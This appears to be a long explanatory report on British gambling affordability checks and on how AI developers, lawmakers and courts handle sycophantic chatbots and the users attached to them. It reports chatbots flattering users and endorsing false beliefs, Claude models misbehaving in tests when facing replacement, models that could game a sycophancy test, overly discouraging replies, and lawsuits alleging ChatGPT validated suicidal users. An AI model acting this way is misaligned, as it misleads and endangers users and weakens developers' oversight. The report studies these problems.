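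MPs debated the petition on February 26, 2024, in a session that could not end in a vote. Many MPs mentioned a local racecourse, according to the transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2024). Philip Davies, a Conservative who owned racehorses and was an unpaid board member of the Racehorse Owners Association, said he was speaking "first and foremost" for bettors. He refused to defend bookmakers, because they objected to limits on gambling while restricting customers who won too often.

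Carolyn Harris, a Labour MP who led a parliamentary group on gambling harm, replied that the thresholds were, if anything, too high. She cited research by Philip Newall and David Zendle, which found that gamblers who suffered no harm spent an average of £16.41 a month, compared with £208.91 for those at highest risk.

The minister, Stuart Andrew, confirmed that the checks would go ahead, but with concessions. Bookmakers would not have to consider a customer's postcode or job title, a practice the petition had called discriminatory. The lighter checks would start at a higher threshold, and the Commission would run a pilot of the full assessments before deciding how to use them. Andrew also pressed bookmakers to agree on a code for their existing checks, and their trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, adopted one that May. He refused to exempt racing, saying he had heard harrowing stories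 of people who had lost money on racing alone.

### The pilot and the decision to go ahead

The lighter checks began in August 2024 for customers whose net deposits reached £500 in 30 days, a threshold the Commission later lowered to £150. Webster and Sutcliffe (2026) found in *Financial vulnerability checks* that 68% of bookmakers had already been running something similar for years, which may be why the new checks caused little trouble. A few bookmakers reported customer complaints, but most noticed no unintended effects. That evidence comes from the bookmakers themselves and covers only the £500 threshold.

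The pilot of financial risk assessments started the next month with some of the largest online companies. It used the records of customers who had previously passed a high-spending threshold, and no customer faced any consequences. *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2025) gives the results of the pilot's second stage, in which three credit agencies made about 1.7 million assessments of about 860,000 accounts. The agencies completed 97% of the assessments without needing anything from the customer, compared with the 80% forecast in the white paper.

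If 3% of accounts need a check and 3% of those checks fail, about 0.1% of all accounts would have a failed check. Out of a million customers, 30,000 would need a check and about 900 might have to send documents or share their bank data another way. These would include people who had recently moved to Britain or changed their name, and customers whose identity the bookmaker had never verified properly.

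The 97% shows that the agencies could usually find the right person, but their ratings could still have been inaccurate, and a check might not help anyone. Bookmakers complained that different agencies gave different results for their customers. The Commission replied in July 2026 that an agency was more likely to miss financial difficulties than to report ones that didn't exist, and that bookmakers' existing methods were much less consistent.

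Two of the agencies also found that the high spenders in the pilot were two to four times as likely as comparable people to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. These ratios support checking high spenders, but they don't prove that gambling caused the debts, and they don't measure how many people a check would flag. If 1% of comparable people had defaulted, 2% to 5% of high spenders would have, and nearly all high spenders would pass that part of the check.

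Bookmakers had a stronger objection, which Rhodes partly accepts in *Financial risk assessments pilot* (2026). Checking 3% of accounts can affect a large share of bookmakers' income, since high spenders provide most of it. MPs heard in 2024 that about 5% of online accounts produced 85% of bookmakers' income from racing. If the checked 3% provided 60% of a company's revenue, and one in ten of those customers halved their spending, revenue would fall by 3%. The Commission expects a loss of this kind, and says it will come mainly from people already in financial difficulty.

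In 2026 the Commission put off an expected decision because it had not finished assessing the pilot. On July 7 it announced that it would go ahead with the checks (Gambling Commission, *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). The first stage will cover only the largest companies and customers who deposit thousands of pounds in a day. The Commission promised not to punish companies in the early stages for failing to act on a check, provided they followed its existing rules.

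Evans (2026), in *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’*, reports that Louie French, the Conservative spokesman on gambling, urged the government to "take control" of the Commission. The government had already welcomed the decision. The racing industry complained that the Commission had not listened to it. In a letter to MPs, summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026), Sarah Gardner rejected that complaint and promised to publish the full evidence in the autumn. She also said the Commission would meet racing's representatives separately from the groups planning the checks.

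By November 17 the Commission had named those groups but had not published its full response to the consultation. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*, reports that the Commission will confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year. It has set no dates for the later stages.

### What the opposition won

| Check | Proposed in 2023 (net loss) | First stage (net deposit) | Final rule (net deposit) |
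|---|---|---|---|
| Light check of public records | £125 in 30 days or £500 in a year | £500 in 30 days | £150 in 30 days, now in force |
| Full assessment, aged 25 or over | £1,000 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days | £5,000 in 24 hours | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days |
| Full assessment, under 25 | £500 in 24 hours or £1,000 in 90 days | £2,500 in 24 hours | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

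The final thresholds are only slightly higher than those proposed in 2023. The daily threshold is unchanged for customers aged 25 or over. Thresholds rose most for those under 25, although the government considered them more vulnerable. The £500-a-year trigger, which the petition expressed as £1.37 a day, has been dropped. The large rise to £5,000 is temporary, but it could last a long time because the next stage has no date.

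The opponents succeeded most clearly on postcodes and job titles, because the petition had named both and the Commission credited feedback for the change. They can claim less credit for checks without documents, which the government had wanted from the start. But pressure from bettors did make it harder to introduce the checks before the pilot had shown that they worked.

Delay may have helped bookmakers more than any of these changes. More than three and a half years after the white paper, no customer has had to undergo a financial risk assessment. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since gambling companies couldn't get the credit data until the end of 2023, and then only for a pilot. Britain also changed government in July 2024. The campaign's contribution to the delay is therefore hard to measure, but the Commission could have moved faster if nobody had objected.

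The opponents failed to get the checks abandoned or racing exempted from them, but they did better on tax. In June 2025 a report on the British Horseracing Authority's website listed both the checks and higher betting tax as threats to racing's finances. That November the government left British racing out of an increase in the tax on online betting. It could do so and still raise money from betting on other sports. Exempting racing from the checks would have been harder to justify, because people in financial trouble often bet on several things.

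### Whose campaign was it?

Betting provides racing with about £350 million a year, according to the Racing Post's *Stark warnings for British racing and the government*. The government estimated that the checks would cost the sport between £8.4 million and £14.9 million a year, at most 1% of its income. Sky Sports' *Affordability checks petition passes 100,000 signatures* reports that industry leaders put the cost at up to £250 million over five years. That is up to £50 million a year, more than three times the government's highest estimate.

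The racing industry also ran most of the campaign. The head of the Jockey Club started the petition, racing's own media promoted it, and a leading trainer helped it reach its target. The sport's governing body, the British Horseracing Authority, even set up the Horseracing Bettors Forum in 2015 and still issues announcements on its behalf.

The petition still wasn't astroturf, because Truesdale put his own name and position on it, so the public could tell who was behind it. Bettors were also genuinely angry, and the forum had opposed an earlier version of the checks well before the petition. The racing industry gave them an organization and an audience, much as vape shops did for American vapers.

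Its control over the wording still affected what the petition asked for. The petition asked the government to drop the planned checks and mentioned racing's finances, but it did not ask bookmakers to stop demanding documents or restricting winning customers, which bettors were already complaining about. Bookmakers had different interests from both racing and bettors, and the Betting and Gaming Council publicly supported checks on higher spenders if they caused no inconvenience. Such checks would let its members drop some of their unpopular document requests.

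Gamblers as a whole were less hostile than the campaign suggested. In the Commission's survey, 74% supported the proposals. Support was lower among people with four or more gambling accounts, but still a majority at 56%. In the Right to Bet survey, which the British Horseracing Authority ran with racing media, more than half of the over 14,000 respondents said they would bet less on racing or stop, but angry bettors were probably more likely to answer. The Commission also had an interest in its survey's result, and the survey described the checks as their designers hoped they would work.

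### Would bettors move to unlicensed sites?

Unlicensed sites offer none of the protections that British law requires, so checks could do harm if they pushed bettors there. In the Right to Bet survey, one in ten respondents said they had used an unlicensed bookmaker, and four in ten said they were prepared to if strict checks came in. Like the vapers who told a pollster that a flavor ban could decide their vote, these bettors had a strong incentive to make the threat. Past use is better evidence than a threat, but it could mean a single bet years ago. *British Horseracing Authority concerned affordability checks will fuel unlicensed gambling* (Planet Sport, October 2023) reported that the authority was still working to substantiate its warning that checks would push bettors to unlicensed sites.

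The Betting and Gaming Council paid for the best-known national estimates of unlicensed gambling. In 2021 PwC estimated that the share of online gamblers using unlicensed sites had risen from 2.2% to 4.5% in about two years. In 2024 the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that 1.5 million people were staking up to £4.3 billion a year with unlicensed operators. Gamblers lose much less than they stake in total, because they bet their winnings again. On games that pay back 95% of stakes, £4.3 billion in bets would mean losses of £215 million.

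The Commission has argued that the industry exaggerates the problem of illegal gambling. It now publishes several measures of it, including research based on bank transactions, instead of relying on one total. The Commission isn't neutral either, because evidence of a large illegal market would count against its checks but also help it ask for more money to fight that market. The government has provided £26 million for this work, according to SoloAzar's *UK regulator highlights progress on financial risk checks and illegal market crackdown*.

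Financial risk assessments can't have caused the unlicensed market's growth so far, because they haven't started. Bookmakers' document requests may have contributed, which would be an argument for replacing them with checks that most customers never notice. Higher gambling taxes will make the effect of the checks harder to isolate, because the taxes could also lead licensed companies to offer worse odds.

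The main risk is what bookmakers do after a check finds a problem. Suppose they close the accounts of 1,000 people in debt. If those who move to unlicensed sites lose twice as much as before, and the rest stop gambling, total losses fall only if fewer than 500 move. A milder response, such as a deposit limit, gives people less reason to leave. The Commission accepts this and has warned companies against closing accounts automatically. Nobody will know how many customers leave until the checks are in use.

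### Betting machines and online poker

Bookmakers had less success when they defended fixed-odds betting terminals, the machines in betting shops on which customers could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds. In May 2018 the government announced that it would cut the maximum stake to £2. Bookmakers warned that shops would close and jobs would be lost. That October the government set a start date of October 2019, later than campaigners had expected. Tracey Crouch, the minister responsible, resigned over the delay. Two weeks later, as MPs from several parties threatened to force an earlier start, the government moved the date to April 2019.

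Few of the machines' users campaigned to keep the £100 stake. Like people who spend heavily on loot boxes, they would have had trouble winning public sympathy, and they had no equivalent of the racing industry to speak for them. The families of people who had killed themselves after gambling opposed the stake, as did a minister who made the delay in cutting it a scandal by resigning. The delay to financial risk assessments has come in smaller steps, each with a technical reason, and no minister has resigned over it.

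American poker players did organize, through the Poker Players Alliance. After Congress made it illegal in October 2006 for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets, the alliance campaigned to have poker exempted, arguing that it was a game of skill. It claimed more than a million members, but basic membership was free, and much of its money came from the online poker industry. In 2010 a House committee approved a bill to license online poker, but it never became law.

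In April 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of the three largest poker sites serving Americans, and the sites abruptly stopped offering real-money games in the United States. Some players waited years to get their money back. Legal online poker sites opened in three states in 2013, but the Justice Department had already narrowed its reading of an older gambling law, so the alliance deserves only part of the credit. By late 2017 industry funding had dwindled and the alliance was asking players for donations. It claimed more than a million members, but most had joined for free.

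## Can developers correct a model without provoking organized opposition?

Developers can reduce opposition, but most of the methods they have tried either leave the unwanted behavior in place for longer or make it easier to bring back. Whether they can avoid opposition depends largely on whether a model can stay warm once it stops flattering users. Experiments from 2026 suggest it can, although simply telling a model to put accuracy first tends to make it cold.

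### Notice, overlap and legacy access

Advance notice takes a developer little effort and gives people time to move their work or say goodbye. Anthropic gave developers using Claude 3 Sonnet six months' notice before it retired the model in July 2025. Some users still held a funeral, but that put less pressure on Anthropic than a petition with 20,000 signatures would have.

How developers announce a model's removal also matters. Wu records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the demonstration that launched GPT-5. This was almost the only warning for people who lost a companion that day. Wu also cites research on software interfaces that recommends marking a feature as outdated and telling people about alternatives before removing it. That works well for programmers who have code to update, but it helps less when people value their history with one model.

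Advance notice also gives opponents a date to organize around. It suits retiring a model better than fixing a safety problem, because a developer that finds its model encouraging delusions can't reasonably leave it running through a 90-day notice period.

During an overlap, the old and new models are both available for a while, as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were for three months. The main drawback is expense. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of offering models rise roughly in proportion to the number offered. A company that releases four models a year and keeps each one for an extra year would run about four extra models at any time. If the old model is harmful, an overlap also prolongs the harm to people who choose to keep using it.

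A developer can keep the old behavior available only to existing users, as Replika did with sexual role-play. This method works best when the main danger is to newcomers, because the people most involved with the behavior keep it.

### Personality settings and gradual changes

OpenAI responded to complaints about GPT-5's manner mainly by letting users adjust it. In November 2025 it added styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky to GPT-5.1. A month later it let users set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to "more," "less" or "default," according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes these controls as an attempt to fix the model's lack of warmth. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it cited the controls among the improvements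 that made the retirement possible.

Settings can satisfy people who liked GPT-4o's manner, but they can't restore a particular companion. The user who said "he's not Rui" could turn up the warmth and still not get Rui back. Settings may also bring back some of the flattery. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users that they can keep the same capabilities and adjust only the "vibe." Research on warmth gives some reason to doubt that the two are so separate.

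A developer can also change behavior gradually under one product name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Small updates give users no single date to protest, and no model disappears from the menu. But users who sense a change and get no explanation may feel deceived, and the most common demand in Wu's sample was for OpenAI to explain its decisions. Undocumented changes also make users' reactions harder to study. Naito covered only the first 48 hours after GPT-5's launch, partly because OpenAI kept changing the model without documenting it, so outsiders couldn't tell which version people were reacting to. A developer could avoid many of these problems by publishing a schedule of changes, though that would again give opponents a date to organize around.

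### Keeping a retired model's weights

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same commitment for models it would use heavily inside the company from then on. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record any preferences they express, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

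Anthropic gave several reasons, including the loss to users who value a particular model. Another was that in tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Most speculatively, the company wrote that models might have experiences that matter morally. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's replies included a request for more support for users attached to models facing retirement, and Anthropic then published a page of advice for them.

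Preserving a model's weights doesn't let anyone use the model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights as more than he had seen from other AI companies, but wrote that much remained to be done on access. Anthropic soon went further with Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company formally retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying subscribers, and to programmers on request. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, and it made no such promise about other models.

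Continued access is a generous way to retire a model that has become too expensive, but with a harmful model it would prolong the harm. If Anthropic keeps the models with the most devoted followings, it could also encourage people attached to other models to campaign for them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. That hope may make it harder for some users to move on, since *Reactance Versus Rationalization* found that people accept a loss more readily when they are sure it will last.

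### Can a model stay warm without flattering?

A warm reply to the woman with the café plan could tell her that it makes sense to want a place of her own, and then ask about the rent. This would treat her kindly without falsely praising her plan, as flattery would. But models learn from human writing, in which people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other, so training a model to be warm may also make it flatter people.

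Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had a model rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then compared it with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

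On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', with average increases on individual tests ranging from 4.9 to 8.6 points. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down suggested that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected this, but the warm one sympathized and agreed. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the results for plain questions.

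Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the earlier damage. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included this check for only two models.

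Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that explanation. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, with the original replies in one version and warm replies in another. Training on the original replies hurt performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. One Llama model's score on math problems fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original replies, but rose to 41% after training on the warm ones. Its score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. Shi and colleagues think the models got worse because long conversations are poor preparation for short test questions.

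Both findings could be right. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their models were small. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the only model that lost general knowledge was also a small Llama. The newer study also provides little evidence about whether warmth increases flattery. Before any training, its models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time on the test it used, which left little room for an increase.

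Shi and colleagues had some success training models to match their tone to the task, being direct about math, firm when a question invited agreement, and warm when someone needed comfort. This raised the Llama model's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, which still left about nine in ten sycophantic. Training in a uniformly warm tone left the share at 3.7%.

There is better news from current models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages. In 390 scenarios they checked whether the model gave in to the user or praised too much. In another 110 they checked whether it was cold, meaning that it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared. They scored the two separately, so that a model could sympathize with someone without losing marks for sycophancy. These are the failure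 rates for two of the models under three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A developer that corrected flattery by demanding only accuracy would therefore risk the coldness that GPT-5's critics complained about. The balanced instructions achieved about 70% of the reduction in sycophancy for Gemini and 80% for Astra, with almost no coldness.

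These results probably overstate how well the balanced instructions work, because the researchers adjusted them by hand to do well on their own test. The researchers changed only the instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues note that no training method has yet been shown to fix sycophancy reliably, and that even carefully filtered training data can produce it. The scenarios were hard by design, so the failure rates are likely to be higher than in ordinary use.

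A chatbot's warmth may mislead users even without flattery. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm. Warmth didn't change how they checked answers, and only seven participants mentioned it, so most may not have noticed its influence. It had no significant effect on their overall accuracy.

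### How a fix can wear off

A developer can undo a fix without deciding to. Suppose retraining cuts the share of bad business plans that a model praises from 50% to 20%. Every two weeks, the developer tests several new versions on users and releases the one that gets the most thumbs-up ratings or brings the most people back. The versions differ slightly in many ways, including how often they praise. If users mildly prefer praise, each release will tend to praise a little more than the last. An extra two points each time would bring the rate back to 50% after 15 releases, or about seven months. The developer would not list the change in the release notes, because nobody would have intended it.

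A developer could miss a gradual return of sycophancy even if it tested every version. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it reported no increase in sycophancy compared with the version from a week earlier. But if a test can't reliably detect changes smaller than three points, a two-point rise in each new version could go unnoticed. Comparing each version with the one released just after the fix would reveal the trend.

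OpenAI's April 2025 update was a faster case of the same problem. The company later admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback," according to Georgetown Law. There is less evidence that sycophancy returns gradually. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that models had become more sycophantic over time, so other parts of training may be limiting it.

### Release tests and what developers publish

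A test can block a release only if the developer decides beforehand what result would be unacceptable and gives someone the authority to stop the launch. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release. That October, it introduced a test for emotional reliance, which checks whether replies encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

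In the current version of that test, simulated users try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation. The test counts every reply that breaks OpenAI's policies, whereas the company's standard tests cover only the last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. But a model could pass all three tests and still praise the café plan, because bad business advice doesn't necessarily make anyone emotionally dependent.

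Anthropic included sycophancy in the alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 described sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but noted a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Publishing both results is good practice, since a model can score better on sycophancy just by becoming more discouraging. But an improvement on the previous model doesn't show how bad a result would have stopped the launch.

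A test also loses its value if developers train models to pass it. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train on FIGS, because a model could learn to score well with the program that grades it and still flatter people. OpenAI already takes a similar precaution with some other tests. For example, it waited until it had finished training Astra to build a test of whether the model respects a refused request.

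OpenAI has a clearer general rule than Anthropic on notice before retirement. It usually keeps models available for 90 days after their successors come out, but it has made exceptions. Anthropic has promised more about what happens after retirement.

Replika differs from OpenAI and Anthropic because it sells attachment. It charged subscribers for a romantic partner, so a fix that weakened the bond would give them less reason to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell an assistant, but they also want people to like it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging," while Anthropic wants a "warm relationship" with users. OpenAI states in its system card that its model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

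### Should users be able to choose?

Adults make many choices that others think unwise, and choosing a chatbot's tone is a fairly modest one. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it wanted to expand users' freedom "within appropriate safeguards," on the principle of treating adults like adults. Choice can also reduce resentment. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people expected to mourn a changed companion less if they could switch back. Some users also have good reasons for their preference. For example, an autistic person may find a steady, familiar manner easier to follow.

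But the people who choose a warmer chatbot may be the ones it serves worst. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained lost the most accuracy when users were sad, and a lonely person has more reason than most to choose a warmer setting. ChatGPT also applies the setting to new conversations, so what someone chooses on a good day still applies in a crisis. OpenAI could override the setting at such moments, but that would repeat the argument over routing.

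The choice may also be poorly informed. In the short trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, more than half of the participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the neutral and challenging ones. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues mistook flattery for objectivity, and people who make that mistake have not agreed to be flattered.

A developer could easily overlook the damage from a warmer setting. If 10% of users chose it, and it raised the model's error rate by 11 percentage points when they stated a false belief, the error rate across all users who stated one would rise by only 1.1 points.

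It is unclear whether ChatGPT's warmth setting makes the model more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing models to be warm reduced their performance less than training them to be warm, and that the reduction varied more between models. Still, one model's performance fell by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing sycophancy results for each setting.

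The objection is strongest against settings that change what a model is willing to tell people. A developer could let users choose a model's warmth, response length and emoji use while holding every version to the same standard on correcting mistakes, and the FIGS results suggest that this is at least partly achievable. These options would satisfy people who missed a friendly manner, but not someone who wants to hear that the café is a good idea. The developer would still have to decide whether to refuse that request.

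## How have lawmakers, regulators and courts dealt with attached users?

The first American laws on companion chatbots cover disclosure, self-harm and the protection of minors. In September 2026, California also restricted flattery, but only for users under 18 and only from July 2027. Bereaved families lobbied for chatbot rules, and trade groups lobbied to soften them. GPT-4o's defenders also appealed to public bodies, with no known result.

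### What the rules require

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Covers flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Disclose that the companion is AI and respond to signs of self-harm | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Seven companies must answer questions | Not directly |
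| State attorneys general's letter | Sent in December 2025, not binding | Test for sycophancy and report it | Yes, for all ages |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | In force since July 2026 | Limit manipulation and dependence | Indirectly |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026, with most duties from July 2027 | Limit children's use and what chatbots may tell them | Yes, for under-18s |

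New York acted first. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the state's law resembles the one California passed later that year. At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, companies must tell users that they are not talking to a person. Companies must also refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services.

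California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). Under the text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), companies must disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexual images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs," which may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. But a chatbot could praise the café plan extravagantly without breaking either state's law.

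The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and make money from users' engagement. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so the companies had to answer but did not have to change their products.

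China's regulators were more concerned with dependence. Their December 2025 draft rules barred companies from designing humanlike services to replace social contact or induce addiction. The rules also banned emotional manipulation and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A company could violate them by using flattery to keep people talking, though not every unearned compliment would count as manipulation under the draft.

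### Officials who addressed flattery directly

On December 9, 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Replika's developer, Luka. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes their requests. The attorneys general called sycophantic replies "dark patterns," meaning designs that undermine people's ability to choose for themselves. They asked companies to test for such replies before release, name an executive responsible for them, and separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety. Four months earlier, three former federal consumer protection officials had raised many of the same points in Georgetown Law's list of open questions.

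The letter has no legal force, but the attorneys general who wrote it can sue companies under their states' consumer protection laws. They asked companies to recall a chatbot if they could not stop its dangerous sycophantic replies, which could mean attached users lose it overnight. They also asked companies to publish the specific changes they make to training when they find such replies, which would give GPT-4o's defenders some of the explanation they had asked for.

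Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law is also called "Adam's Law," after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" when the user is a child. They must also try to prevent a companion from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand them in a special way, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

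The ban on flattery leaves out much of what researchers count as sycophancy. Suppose a 16-year-old shows a chatbot her poems and says she plans to leave school to sell them. The chatbot would probably break the rule if it called her the greatest poet of her generation. Calmly agreeing with her plan could do her more harm, even though it involves no praise.

SB 1119 will also require companies, by default, to turn off a companion's memory of earlier conversations and limit children to two hours of chat a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although the law allows more memory for users aged 16 and over if the company adds safeguards. In July 2027, a teenager who already has a companion could find that it has lost its memory of their past conversations, and the law doesn't require the company to warn them.

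A company that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. Adults who want a romantic companion will therefore depend on age checks, and some may object to the checks more than to the protections.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in timing. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, and California laws normally take effect on January 1, but most of the new protections don't begin until July 1. Unless legislators correct this, companies will have no duty under either law to give minors break reminders during the first half of 2027.

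### Who asked for softer rules?

Trade groups did most of the documented lobbying against California's bills, much as sellers did before the FDA's reversal on flavored vapes. Early versions of SB 243 required independent audits. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the committee that legislators removed this requirement after the industry explained the costs and the risk to confidential information.

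A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering children AI companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations. The Senate narrowed the bill by removing provisions that "raised opposition concerns," according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* lists the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations among the opponents.

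Newsom still vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed lobbying by technology companies. Teenagers who liked their companions might have agreed with Newsom's reasoning, but there is no sign that any of them asked for the veto.

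SB 1119 changed considerably between the June 2026 draft and the version Newsom signed.

| Subject | June draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Bans "excessively sycophantic" replies | Bans disproportionate praise or flattery |
| Independent audits | Every year | First by 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years |
| Smaller companies | No exemption from audits | Exempt until 2032 if yearly revenue is under $500 million |
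| Punitive damages | Available | Not mentioned |
| Romance | No specific ban | Bans simulated romantic interest in a child |

Most of these changes addressed the industry's objections. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce had criticized the audits and punitive damages, and called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and its definition subjective. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, had complained about the cost of audits and argued that the ban on sycophancy was too vague and might violate freedom of speech. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists amendments on August 17 and 28 but not who requested them.

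Other groups influenced the bill. Oakland Privacy, which wanted the law to protect adults too, had also suggested audits every two years. Children's advocates and a teachers' union had asked for limits on simulated intimacy, and the ban on romance partly met their request.

The final law's wording on flattery is narrower than the draft's but may be easier to enforce. The draft would have required a prosecutor to show that a reply validated the child in order to increase engagement, or had that effect, and that it was likely to undermine the child's ability to choose. The final law requires a prosecutor to show only that the praise was excessive for the context and that the company did not take reasonable measures against it.

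OpenAI supported the law, saying it combines "strong protections with continued access" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed their own rules as a ballot measure. They halted the effort after child safety and civil society groups criticized the measure and the way the two organizations had proposed it.

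The committee's lists of supporters and opponents include no organization of chatbot users. Individual users may have written to legislators, but they did not form a visible lobby. Adults had little reason to oppose a bill about children, and the teenagers it affects can't vote.

Bereaved parents had more influence. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming a bond with a Character.AI chatbot, testified for SB 243 at several hearings, according to the office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author. Parents who believe that a chatbot contributed to their child's death have a far larger stake than most people who benefit from a fix to a model's behavior, and they can speak to legislators in person.

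### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Families have also gone to court. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits. Coordination lets one judge manage the questions that similar cases share, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. Some of the 33 cases may not concern GPT-4o.

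In the best-known group of cases, two legal organizations filed seven suits on November 6, 2025, for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary that cites the Associated Press, lists wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence among the claims. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI expressed sorrow and said it was reviewing the complaints.

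Several of the allegations concern validation. One suit alleges that ChatGPT called a 23-year-old man a "hero" and praised his suicide note in the hours before his death. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a July 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the manic thinking of a man with bipolar disorder, who then tried to kill himself.

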